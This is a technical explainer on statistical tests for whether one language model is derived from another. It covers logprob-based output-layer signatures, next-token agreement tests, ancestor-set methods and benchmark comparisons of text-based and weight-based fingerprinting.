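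The operator also reports the probabilities and could falsify them. An auditor who can send prompts can partly check them, because a token with a reported probability of 0.5 should appear in about half of the replies to the same prompt at temperature 1. To pass that check, the operator would have to sample from the altered probabilities as well as report them, and large alterations would make its product worse.

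### The signature of the output layer

From a much larger set of probabilities, an auditor can learn something about the weights themselves. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden state, by an output matrix *W* that has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called a logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

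A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might compute its logits from a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. Every list of logits it can produce then lies in the 4,096-dimensional space spanned by the columns of *W*. A toy model with three tokens, a hidden state of one number, and *W* = (2, 1, −3) gives the logits (2, 1, −3) when the hidden state is 1 and (1, 0.5, −1.5) when it is 0.5. All its outputs lie on one line, so it can never produce (1, −2, 1). Within each list, logprobs differ from logits by the same amount for every token, so an auditor can remove the difference by subtracting the list's average from each entry.

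Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proposed this space as a signature for identifying models. Any *d* outputs that are not combinations of one another determine the whole space, but not *W* itself, because many matrices have columns that span the same space. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. They also collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose design was secret. These outputs spanned at most 4,600 to 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would add spurious dimensions.

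The 20 alternatives from an ordinary reply are far too few for this check. The hidden state has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so practically any 20 values would fit any model. The auditor needs logprobs for at least 4,098 tokens at the same position to detect a mismatch with the source's output layer.

Some interfaces let an auditor find the probability of a token they wouldn't normally return. They offer a setting called logit bias, which adds a number *b* to the logit of a chosen token and so multiplies the token's odds by *e*ᵇ. If a token has a probability of 0.001, a bias of 10 multiplies its odds by 22,026, from about 0.001 to about 22. Its probability rises to 0.957, so the interface now returns it. The auditor divides the new odds by 22,026 to get the original odds, then converts them to a probability. If each call returns 20 tokens and one serves as a fixed reference, each call measures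 19 new tokens, so 4,098 tokens take 216 calls.

A provider can prevent this recovery of full outputs by removing logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to recover them, but noted that customers also use logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words. A service following Kim and Lee's proposed standard could return one logprob per token without offering logit bias, which would allow screening without exposing the model's output layer.

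### Forging a signature

Anyone who has learned a model's output space through its interface can adjust another model's outputs to fit that space. A provider could use this to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described a signature that is much harder to forge. Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the output layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The output layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, so every output lies on the ellipsoid's surface.

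In two dimensions, stretching a circle of radius 1 to three times its width gives the ellipse *x*²/9 + *y*² = 1. The point (3, 0) lies on this ellipse, but (2, 1) does not, because 4/9 + 1 is about 1.44, not 1. To check a real output, the auditor undoes the stretching and sees whether the result has the right length.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models, adjusting each model's outputs to fit the others' spaces as a forger would. Each model's outputs were still closest to its own ellipsoid, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished OLMo-2 from the last checkpoint before it.

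An attacker without the weights would have to reconstruct the ellipsoid from outputs to forge this signature. An ellipsoid in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so a model with *d* = 4,096 would require about 8.4 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The computing time for the fit grows with the sixth power of *d*. By a rough extrapolation, the fit for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though Finlayson and colleagues could not rule out a faster method. Open models lack this protection because anyone with the weights can calculate the ellipsoid directly.

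A fixed temperature other than 1 only changes the size of the ellipsoid, so the auditor can still recognise it. But if the interface returns fewer than *d* probabilities, the true model's outputs fall inside a projection of the ellipsoid instead of on its surface. An output outside this projection rules the model out, but one inside it may have come from many other models.

### Signatures of fine-tuned models

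A match shows that the suspect uses the source's output layer, since two separate training runs would practically never produce the same signature. It does not show that the other layers came from the source, because the suspect's developer could have retrained or replaced them. A mismatch is much weaker evidence against derivation, because fine-tuning that changes the output layer also changes the signature. Finlayson and colleagues called their 2024 test one-sided for this reason, and noted that a dishonest provider could evade it with slight fine-tuning.

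Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, tested how much fine-tuning a signature can survive. They fine-tuned either the attention layers or the output layer of Google's Gemma, which has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that leaves the original matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. They then measured how far the outputs lay from Gemma's original space and how many new dimensions 300 outputs added to it.

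| Suspect | Average distance from Gemma's space | Dimensions added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA in the attention layers | 0.00007–0.00011 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA in the output layer | 670,000–760,000 | 11–22 |
| Gemma-2, a later model | 550,000 | 300 |

The one extra dimension in the first two rows comes from converting probabilities back into logits. Fine-tuning the attention layers left the signature intact, so an auditor could identify those derivatives from the distance alone. The auditor would miss derivatives with a modified output layer, which lay further from Gemma's space than Gemma-2 did.

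Counting dimensions still revealed the relationship. If the thin matrices have rank *r*, their product has at most *r* independent columns, so LoRA can add at most *r* dimensions to the output space. Yang and Wu used ranks of 16, 32 and 64, and even rank 64 added no more than 22 dimensions. For Gemma-2, by contrast, each of the 300 outputs added a new dimension. The counts hardly changed when the simulated interface returned only the highest probability, as long as it also allowed logit bias.

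Fine-tuning the whole model has no such limit, because it can change every entry of *W*. The new output space may then add as many dimensions as an unrelated model's would. When Yang and Wu collected 3,000 outputs from Gemma-2, the count rose to 2,052, roughly the full size of the hidden state. They concluded that Google had either fine-tuned Gemma extensively or trained Gemma-2 from scratch, but they could not tell which from the count. The angles between the two spaces might be more informative, because light fine-tuning should tilt a space only slightly. Ritch's Spanner makes a similar comparison between layers when the auditor has the weights.

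## How do the tests adapt when only predicted tokens come back?

An auditor who gets only text from a service can estimate token probabilities from repeated replies and run the training-order test on the estimates. This still tests for independence, but it requires the source's training transcript. The auditor can also ask the suspect, the source and some unrelated models to continue the same unfinished sentences, then check whether the suspect agrees with the source unusually often. This requires only queries, but it tests for unusual similarity rather than independence.

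### Estimating a probability by counting

Suppose a training example begins "The committee met on Tuesday to" and continues with "discuss". The auditor sends the opening to the suspect model 16 times at temperature 1 and notes the first token of each reply. If six of the 16 replies begin with "discuss", the estimated probability is 6/16, or 0.375. The standard error is about 0.12, so the true probability could easily be 0.25 or 0.5.

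Rough estimates are enough because the training-order test uses only the ranking of the passages. The p-value stays valid however poor the estimates are, because the sampling errors are independent of how the source's developer shuffled the data. These errors may hide a real correlation but do not make a false positive more likely.

Even a single reply per passage is useful. The estimated probability is then either 1 or 0, which sorts the passages into two groups. Sorting them perfectly into equal halves would give a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true probabilities. In an experiment on OLMo-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.71 from one reply per passage. Next-token probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, which may be why a single reply puts most passages in the right group.

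The experiment used 3 million passages from the model's second pass through its training data. The prompt was 16 tokens long, and the reference model was a later OLMo release. The table's last column gives the approximate test statistic *t* for each p-value.

| Replies per passage | Total queries | Rank correlation with true logprobs | *p* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 |
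| 4 | 12 million | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 |
| 16 | 48 million | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 |

The ranking became more accurate with every increase in sampling, but the p-value was worse with 16 replies than with four, perhaps by chance. Raising the rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.92 should increase *t* by only about 8%, or 0.4. Across different random samples of passages, *t* has a standard deviation of about 1. It varies less when the passages stay the same, but probably still enough to turn the expected rise into a small fall.

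If the right token never appears in the samples, its estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm. The auditor must then substitute a small positive number before subtracting the reference model's logprob, and the choice of number can affect the final ranking.

### Spending a fixed number of queries

An auditor with a limited number of queries learns more by sending new passages than by repeating the same ones. Repeating a passage reduces only the sampling error in its estimate. A larger error arises because some passages are easier to continue than others, regardless of when the source model saw them. Adding passages averages out both errors.

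Roughly, if the estimated ranking has a correlation of *c* with the true one, the correlation with training order is multiplied by about *c*, and the auditor needs about 1/*c*² times as many passages to compensate. Matching a million exact probabilities would therefore take about 2 million queries with one reply per passage, 5.6 million with four, and 19 million with 16. Sampling error matters more than this calculation assumes when the auditor subtracts a reference model, because the subtraction removes much of the real variation between passages but none of the error. One reply per passage is still the best use of each query. If Kuditipudi and colleagues had used their 12 million queries on 12 million different passages, *t* would have been around 7.2 instead of 4.9.

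The choice of passages also affects how many replies the auditor needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how much evidence a reply gives of a small change in the model's weights. When only two tokens are possible, the evidence per reply is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*², where *p* is the probability of one of them and *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, this expression equals 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when one token has a probability of 1%, so the auditor would need about 25 times as many replies in the second case to detect the same shift in the logits.

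An auditor could therefore use the reference model to find passages where the next token has a probability of about 50%. This selection would not invalidate the p-value, because the reference model is independent of the order in which the passages appeared in the source model's training.

### What the queries cost

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that the training-order test would cost $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's prices. That covers 8 million passages of eight tokens each, with one token of output for every position tested. Half of the money pays for input and half for output, at $1.60 per million output tokens. If the service returns a token without its probability, one reply per position costs the same but gives a noisier result.

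The OLMo experiment tested only one position per passage. At those prices, it would have cost about $24 with one reply per passage and $384 with 16.

These figures hold only if the auditor can stop a reply after one token. The lowest limit an OpenAI customer can set is 16 tokens, according to its reference page. If the model wrote all 16 every time, the $179 estimate would rise to about $1,523, and the cheapest version of the OLMo experiment would cost $96.

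### Problems with chat services

The training-order test works best when the suspect continues the text, but a chat model normally answers it instead. Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, so an auditor could put the opening of the training example there. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards don't support this, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno. With these models, the auditor would have to ask for a continuation in an ordinary message, and the reply might begin with a remark such as "Sure" instead of the next word.

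Hidden reasoning is an obstacle here, as it is for logprobs. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many providers. He had to leave out models whose reasoning customers could not switch off. He also excluded some leading chat models that used 40 to 60 output tokens for a single visible word without showing any reasoning. Other providers ignored the instruction to turn reasoning off.

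None of these problems would produce false positives in the training-order test, but they could easily hide the correlation it looks for. The OLMo result with one reply per passage implies a correlation of roughly 0.002, which is so small that a little more noise could make it undetectable.

### Comparing the most likely tokens

Without the training transcript, the auditor can compare models by the tokens they predict. The test by Nikolić and colleagues works as follows.

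1. Draw *n* prompts at random from a large collection of unfinished sentences. One example is "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Send every prompt to the suspect, the source and a set of control models that are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. Record the first token of each reply at temperature 0.
3. Calculate *μ*, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the source give the same token. Do the same for the suspect and each control *i* to get *μ*ᵢ.
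4. For each control, use a z-test to check whether *μ* is higher than *μ*ᵢ by more than chance would explain.
5. Correct for the number of tests, and report descent only if the source beats every control.

If the service does not allow temperature 0, the auditor can send each prompt several times and take the most frequent answer.

The z-test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

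*z* = (*μ* − *μ*ᵢ)/√(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

where *m* is the average of the two rates. Suppose that the suspect agrees with the source on 42% of prompts and with the closest control on 35%. With 100 prompts, *z* is about 1.0 and the p-value is 0.15, so the difference could well be chance. With 1,000 prompts, *z* is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.0006. About 260 prompts would be enough to reach 0.05.

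The correction in step 5 is the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With ten controls and an overall level of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. In practice, the correction rarely changes the verdict, because the largest p-value usually comes from the control most similar to the suspect, and its threshold is still the uncorrected 0.05.

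### Using the same prompts twice

The standard z-test compares rates from two separate samples, but here both rates come from the same prompts and the same suspect replies. Some prompts have an obvious continuation that nearly every model gives, so the source and the control tend to agree with the suspect on the same prompts.

A paired test, such as McNemar's, accounts for this by using only the prompts where exactly one of the two agrees with the suspect. The table shows a possible result for the example with 1,000 prompts.

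| | Control agrees with suspect | Control disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Source agrees with suspect | 300 | 120 |
| Source disagrees | 50 | 530 |

As before, the source agrees with the suspect on 420 prompts and the control on 350. The 300 prompts where both agree and the 530 where neither does don't help show which is closer to the suspect. Of the other 170, only the source agrees on 120 and only the control on 50, so *z* = (120 − 50)/√170, or about 5.4. The ordinary test gave 3.2 for the same data.

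If the source's agreements with the suspect were unrelated to the control's, the ordinary and paired tests would both give about 3.2. If the source and the control never agreed with the suspect on the same prompt, the paired result would fall to 2.5, but that is unlikely for two competent models. The ordinary test is therefore usually too cautious, and an auditor could get the same result from fewer prompts with the paired test.

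Both tests also treat the prompts as independent draws. Nikolić and colleagues had five language models write the prompts. If many of them were near copies of one another, the effective number of prompts would be smaller than the raw count.

### What the p-value leaves out

A more serious limitation is that this calculation treats only the choice of prompts as random. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the difference would hold on new prompts, but it doesn't show why the models are alike.

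Adding prompts cannot solve this problem. Two models will rarely agree with the suspect at exactly the same rate, so with enough prompts every difference becomes significant. The verdict then depends only on whether the source agrees with the suspect more often than every control does. If the suspect is independent, and the source and ten controls are equally likely to agree with it most often, the source will still come first one time in 11. A large enough test will then produce a false finding of descent with an arbitrarily small p-value. With 57 controls, this error occurs one time in 58.

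Under that assumption, 1/11 is a better measure of the evidence than the p-value from the z-test. But the assumption is doubtful, since an accuser usually picks a suspect because it resembles the source.

### Results on public models

Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on two benchmarks with more than 600 models, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. The first has ten popular base models and 100 fine-tunes of them. The second has 57 smaller base models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known parent. The method had to pick the parent from all the base models, with the rest serving as controls, rather than check a single named source.

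| Prompts | Precision, first benchmark | Recall, first benchmark | Precision, second benchmark | Recall, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues report overall precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90% with 3,000 prompts. As the table shows, additional prompts help detect distant derivatives, but they also make coincidental similarities statistically significant, which lowers precision. In most statistical tests, more data would improve both precision and recall.

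Recall cannot rise much further, because the true parent was the model closest to the suspect in only 93% of cases on the first benchmark and 89% on the second. More prompts would not help in the remaining cases, where another base model resembles the suspect more than its parent does.

The precision figures are limited evidence of how often the test would falsely accuse an independent developer. Every suspect in the first benchmark descends from one of the ten base models, so an error there means naming the wrong parent. When Nikolić and colleagues gave the test a named source to check, precision came close to 100%. But the wrong sources in that experiment were random base models, and the suspect's real parent could still be among the controls, where it would easily beat the wrong source. A model trained from scratch has no parent to include among the controls, so it lacks this protection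 against a false accusation.

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because when developers had not named a model's parent, Nikolić and colleagues inferred it from the model's name, its description or the similarity of its weights.

### Choosing controls

The controls determine how much agreement counts as unusual. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second. The second benchmark includes models for specialised fields such as medicine and programming, and four random controls seldom include a good match for them.

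If the source and the suspect both specialise in programming, general-purpose controls set too low a baseline for agreement, because the two models will agree on many prompts simply through their shared specialty. Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls from the source's own field. A control derived from the source causes the opposite error. It will agree with the suspect almost as often as the source does, which hides a real relationship.

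The best controls against a false accusation are models trained separately on similar data, with a similar design. Base models in the second benchmark agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium agreed on 64%. An auditor who suspected that one came from the other, and used only controls from other families, would probably get a positive result even if the suspicion were wrong. A third GPT-2 model among the controls would make the comparison much fairer.

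Company A benefits from weak controls and Startup B from strong ones, so neither should choose the controls alone. The auditor could finalize the list of controls before querying the suspect model, which would also stop either side from later dropping models that weaken its case.

### Choosing prompts

Prompts with an obvious next word waste queries, because all models answer them alike. Nikolić and colleagues therefore tried choosing prompts more selectively. They drew 64 candidates for each prompt they needed, ran them on the source and control models, and kept the one that best separated models that had mostly agreed so far. This cut the average agreement between base models from 33% to 6%.

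With these prompts, the test needed about 500 queries to the suspect instead of 3,000 to reach similar precision and recall. The extra work is in running the source and the controls, which the auditor can often do cheaply. But the selected prompts are no longer independent random draws, so the z-test's guarantees no longer apply.

A prompt can also be too sensitive. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model returns at very low temperatures. At *T* = 0.01, raising the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.01 raises its probability from 50% to 73%. The same change has practically no effect if one token's logit is already higher by 1.

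Chauvin and colleagues use such near-ties to detect whether a service has changed its model since an earlier check. For most of the commercial services they tested, they could find suitable prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. Near-ties are less useful to an auditor looking for derivatives, because even light fine-tuning could reverse them. The most useful prompts for that auditor are those where one token is clearly the most likely for the source but not for other models.

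The company that hosts the model can also affect its answers. In Bruckner's data, repeated answers at temperature 0 were identical for 90.4% of model-question pairs when they came from the same host, and for 84.5% when he pooled answers from different hosts. An auditor who runs the source on one system and queries the suspect on another should therefore expect some disagreement even if the weights are the same.

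### Using the full range of answers

An auditor who samples each prompt many times can compare how often the models give each answer, not just which answer is most likely. Bruckner asked each of his 165 models for things like a random number, a colour or a city, in four languages, usually 30 times per question at temperature 1. Models give some answers far more often than others. When he asked for a number between 1 and 100 in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47.

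He then measured the distance between two models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. It was 0.23 for the same model on two different hosts, and ten of those 34 pairs had distances within the range for different models.

These habits work well for recognising a particular model but less well for tracing its ancestry. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. One model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because of heavy further training. The survey cost $34.44, so it could be a cheap way to find candidates for a more demanding test.

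### Returning a set of possible ancestors

The test by Nikolić and colleagues identifies at most one parent, but a model can have several ancestors, as when a developer fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model or merges two models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of candidates instead. The method aims to include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%, while keeping the set small.

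The Model Provenance Set, or MPS, starts with a pool of candidates and repeats four steps.

1. For every prompt, give each candidate a distance of 0 if its next token matches the suspect's and 1 if it does not.
2. Find the candidate that is closest to the suspect compared with the average of the pool, allowing for random variation.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and find the closest candidate again. Do this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the closest candidate stands out at least as much as the real one.
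4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, move the closest candidate from the pool to the set and start again. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose five candidates agree with the suspect on 55%, 43%, 30%, 30% and 30% of prompts. The average is 37.6%, and shuffling would bring every candidate close to that figure, so the candidate with 55% stands out and joins the set of possible ancestors. The remaining four average about 33%, so the candidate with 43% stands out and joins the set too. The last three agree with the suspect equally often, so the procedure stops with two possible ancestors.

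Qiu and colleagues tested MPS on 455 Hugging Face models with documented parents, using 100,000 prompts. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set MPS returned included both in 96% of cases and had an average of 2.1 members. Coverage fell below the target with too few prompts. It levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors, far more than the 3,000 that Nikolić and colleagues used.

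A second version of MPS compares the meaning of the answers instead of checking for identical tokens. It did better with grandparent models, because exact agreement declines with each round of fine-tuning.

On Nikolić and colleagues' first benchmark, the token version of MPS had 99% precision and 92% recall, compared with 97% and 89% for the older test. The gap was wider when the pool contained no parent. In those cases, the older methods produced more false positives as the number of candidates grew, partly because Qiu and colleagues applied them to each candidate separately and added up the positives.

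### What the guarantee covers

The coverage guarantee applies to similarity, not ancestry. In the proof, Qiu and colleagues define the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. Under this definition, an unrelated model would count as an ancestor if it were the closest candidate. The definition also excludes a grandparent that is further from the suspect than the parent is, so the theorem does not explain the 96% coverage found experimentally for two ancestors.

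The theory does not explain the small sets either. The procedure stops when the remaining candidates are equally distant from the suspect, but unrelated models differ in their distance from it. If one of the three 30% candidates in the example had 31% instead, 100,000 prompts would be more than enough to make the difference significant, and the procedure should add that model too. In theory, it should keep adding unrelated models, and it is unclear why this rarely happened in the experiments.

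Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", where a high value is evidence that the suspect is not derived from any candidate. The score averaged more than 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestors and was close to zero when it did. P-values would average about 0.5 if the null hypothesis were exactly true, so these scores do not behave like ordinary p-values.

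A high score should not clear Startup B. The score can be high because the models are unrelated, but also because the auditor used too few prompts or B trained its copy heavily enough to change its answers.

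## How do tests on written answers compare with tests on weights?

When researchers run both kinds of test on the same models, the best comparisons of weights recognise nearly all derivatives, while comparisons of written answers miss most of them. A model's answers vary from one reply to the next, and independently trained models often write much the same thing. The best text methods use the source model's weights to choose the prompts or score the replies.

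### Comparing answers to fixed questions

The simplest approach is to ask both models the same questions and compare what they write. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a basic version called SEF (sentence embedding fingerprinting). Its questions come from four public collections and cover arithmetic using facts from a passage, moral dilemmas, biomedicine and programming.

SEF uses an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The auditor converts every reply into such a list and averages the lists for each model. The score is the cosine similarity between the two averages. Averaging discards which answer belongs to which question, so two models that disagree on many answers can still score high if they write about the same topics in the same style.

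Two other methods with fixed prompts keep more detail. LLMmap uses eight questions and a neural network trained to recognise models by their replies. Model Equality Testing (MET), developed to find out which model a service is running, checks whether two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. This is a stricter test than one for descent, because a fine-tuned model writes differently from its parent.

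### Questions that the source gets wrong

Manuscript scholars look for shared copying errors because two scribes seldom make the same odd mistake independently. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to exam questions, using a six-step method of the same name.

1. Take 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Put each one to the source four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter.
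2. Read the source's logits for the four letters and note which option it prefers each time.
3. Keep the questions on which the source prefers the same wrong option in at least three of the four rotations. Averaged over the rotations, its logprob for that option must be at least as high as for the best alternative.
4. Put the same questions to an unrelated model, and drop those on which it picks the source's wrong option half the time or more.
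5. Rank the remaining questions and keep the top 40. The ranking favours wrong answers that the source strongly prefers and the unrelated model rarely gives.
6. Ask the suspect these 40 questions in all four rotations. The score is the share of the 160 replies that give the source's wrong answer, with unreadable replies counted as mismatches.

Only the last step involves the suspect model, and it requires just text. The earlier steps require the source model's logits, which its developer has and anyone can compute if the model is open.

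Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version chose the same option as the base model 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, the counts were 39 and 10. Random guessing among four options would produce 10 matches on average.

The main experiment used 56 public models from seven lineages, forming 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The table shows how much each stage of the selection contributed.

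| How the 40 questions were chosen | AUROC | Related pairs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14% |
| At random among those the source gets wrong | 0.844 | 44% |
| Also filtered for stability and rarity | 0.948 | 67% |
| Also ranked | 0.967 | 88% |

On the same pairs, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.556 for the next-token agreement that Nikolić and colleagues use. Much of that gap came from the prompt format. Chat models normally receive a message inside a template, which adds markers and sometimes a default system prompt. The experiment sent plain text to pretrained sources but used templates for most of their derivatives. When Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to every model, next-token agreement reached 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965. At a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma still detected 90% of related pairs, compared with 82% for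 next-token agreement.

Stemma's main advantage is therefore that a model's choice of answer survives a change of format. This matters because a customer of a chat service usually can't remove the template. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, and Stemma's AUROC was 0.995.

As with other benchmarks of this size, the false-positive rate for a new suspect could be quite different from the rate measured on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation. They also note that an operator who knew where the questions came from could train its copy to answer them differently, so they suggest using private questions. Even an honest developer could weaken the evidence by training a derivative until it no longer made its parent's mistakes.

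An older method, TRAP, also builds its prompts from the source's weights. It searches for a string of characters that makes the source give a preset answer, such as a particular number, then checks whether the suspect gives the same answer. Researchers usually class TRAP and Stemma as black-box methods because the suspect returns only text, but an auditor who can only query the source cannot build the prompts for either.

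### Small changes to a prompt

An auditor can also change a prompt slightly and observe how each model's answer shifts. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, starts with two unfinished pieces of code. It makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with similar ones, then collects 20 replies to each original and variant, 200 in total. An embedding model converts each prompt and reply into a list of 768 numbers, and the auditor averages the lists for replies to the same prompt.

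For each variant, let Δ*x* be the change in the prompt's list and Δ*y* the change in the average reply's list. ZeroPrint looks for a matrix *J* that links the two:

Δ*y* ≈ *J* Δ*x*

This matrix estimates the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its input. The fingerprint is the average of the matrices for the two pieces of code, and the score is the correlation between this fingerprint and the source's.

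The argument for ZeroPrint's design is a theorem that, under certain approximations, the gradient of a single nonlinear unit carries more information about the unit's weight than the unit's output does. But an auditor without the weights can only estimate a gradient from outputs, and the estimate cannot contain more information than those outputs combined. The theorem may justify comparing replies to related prompts, but it does not show that ZeroPrint recovers information that other text methods cannot.

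The estimate is also rough. Each matrix has about 590,000 entries, but ZeroPrint fits it to only four variants, so many different matrices would fit equally well. The method chooses among them by favouring small entries. Using 14 variants instead of four raised ZeroPrint's AUROC from 0.720 to 0.778.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, avoid estimating a matrix. They take four unfinished pieces of code and make four variants of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Ten replies to each version again make 200. For each of the 16 variants, they compute how far the average reply moves in the embedding space and rescale this shift to length 1. They then subtract the model's mean shift from every shift and compare the two models variant by variant:

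score = (1/16) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)

Here *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the source's and the suspect's shifts for variant *i*, and *r̄* and *s̄* are their means.

An example with two variants and two coordinates shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose the source's replies shift by (1, 0) and (0, 1), a derivative's by (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an unrelated model's by (0.6, 0.8) both times. Without the subtraction, the derivative scores 0.9 and the unrelated model 0.7. The subtraction lowers these scores to 0.3 and 0. The unrelated model scores 0 because its replies shift the same way for both variants.

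Han and colleagues found that the subtraction raised the share of related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate from 33% to 40%. When they shuffled the suspect model's shifts so that the variants no longer matched, the AUROC fell to 0.494, no better than chance.

### Results on the same models

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to compare methods that have different levels of access to a model. It has 149 model instances in seven lineages, each with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen of them serve as sources, and each method compares every source with all 149 instances, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

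The table combines the results of Shao and colleagues with later results for ZeroPrint and SetPrint on the same benchmark. The Pangu allegation was based on the PDF method. "Gradient" compares statistics of the adjustments that training would make to the weights.

| Method | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the source | AUROC | Related pairs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
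| PDF | Weights | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal activations | Internal activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | Weights | Weights | 0.798 | 37% |
| SetPrint | Text | Text | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | Text | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Text | Weights | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Text | Text | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Text | Text | 0.632 | 25% |
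| SEF | Text | Text | 0.581 | 28% |

Full access does not guarantee a good result, since Gradient caught fewer related pairs than SetPrint. But the two methods that compare the weights directly did far better than every method that reads only the suspect's text. They were also faster in a timing test on four models, where each took less than a minute and TRAP took about three hours, most of it spent searching for its prompts.

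Shao and colleagues also break the results down by type of modification. For each type, they report the area under the ROC curve at false-positive rates from 0 to 5%. When rescaled, this area gives the average share of related pairs caught over that range. Random guessing would average 2.5%. Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC followed by this average.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning of a few added weights | Quantization | Merging | Training on another model's outputs |
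|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 0.981; 97% | 1.000; 100% | 1.000; 100% | 1.000; 100% | 1.000; 100% |
| HuRef | 0.984; 82% | 1.000; 100% | 1.000; 100% | 0.985; 94% | 1.000; 100% |
| REEF | 0.843; 59% | 0.986; 83% | 0.851; 58% | 0.936; 73% | 0.843; 49% |
| TRAP | 0.619; 7% | 0.661; 10% | 0.743; 12% | 0.670; 16% | 0.567; 9% |
| MET | 0.505; 10% | 0.509; 6% | 0.589; 18% | 0.568; 18% | 0.561; 11% |
| LLMmap | 0.535; 6% | 0.566; 9% | 0.551; 12% | 0.579; 14% | 0.515; 2% |
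| SEF | 0.542; 7% | 0.532; 3% | 0.534; 8% | 0.578; 11% | 0.516; 8% |

The models in the last column started from the source's weights and were then trained on another model's outputs, so they are derivatives too. No text method caught more than 18% of the derivatives made by any one modification, even quantization, which changes a model's behaviour comparatively little.

### Recognising an unchanged model

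These shares are much lower than the overall figures for the same methods, mostly because of the make-up of the benchmark, LeaFBench. Of its 149 instances, 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models with unchanged weights, run with different system prompts, sampling settings, retrieved documents or simple disguises. If all pairs within a lineage count as related, 97 of the 279 related pairs (35%) compare a source model with an instance that has identical weights.

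A test that detected only identical weights would therefore detect 35% of the related pairs. MET detected 36%, ZeroPrint 37% and SetPrint 40%.

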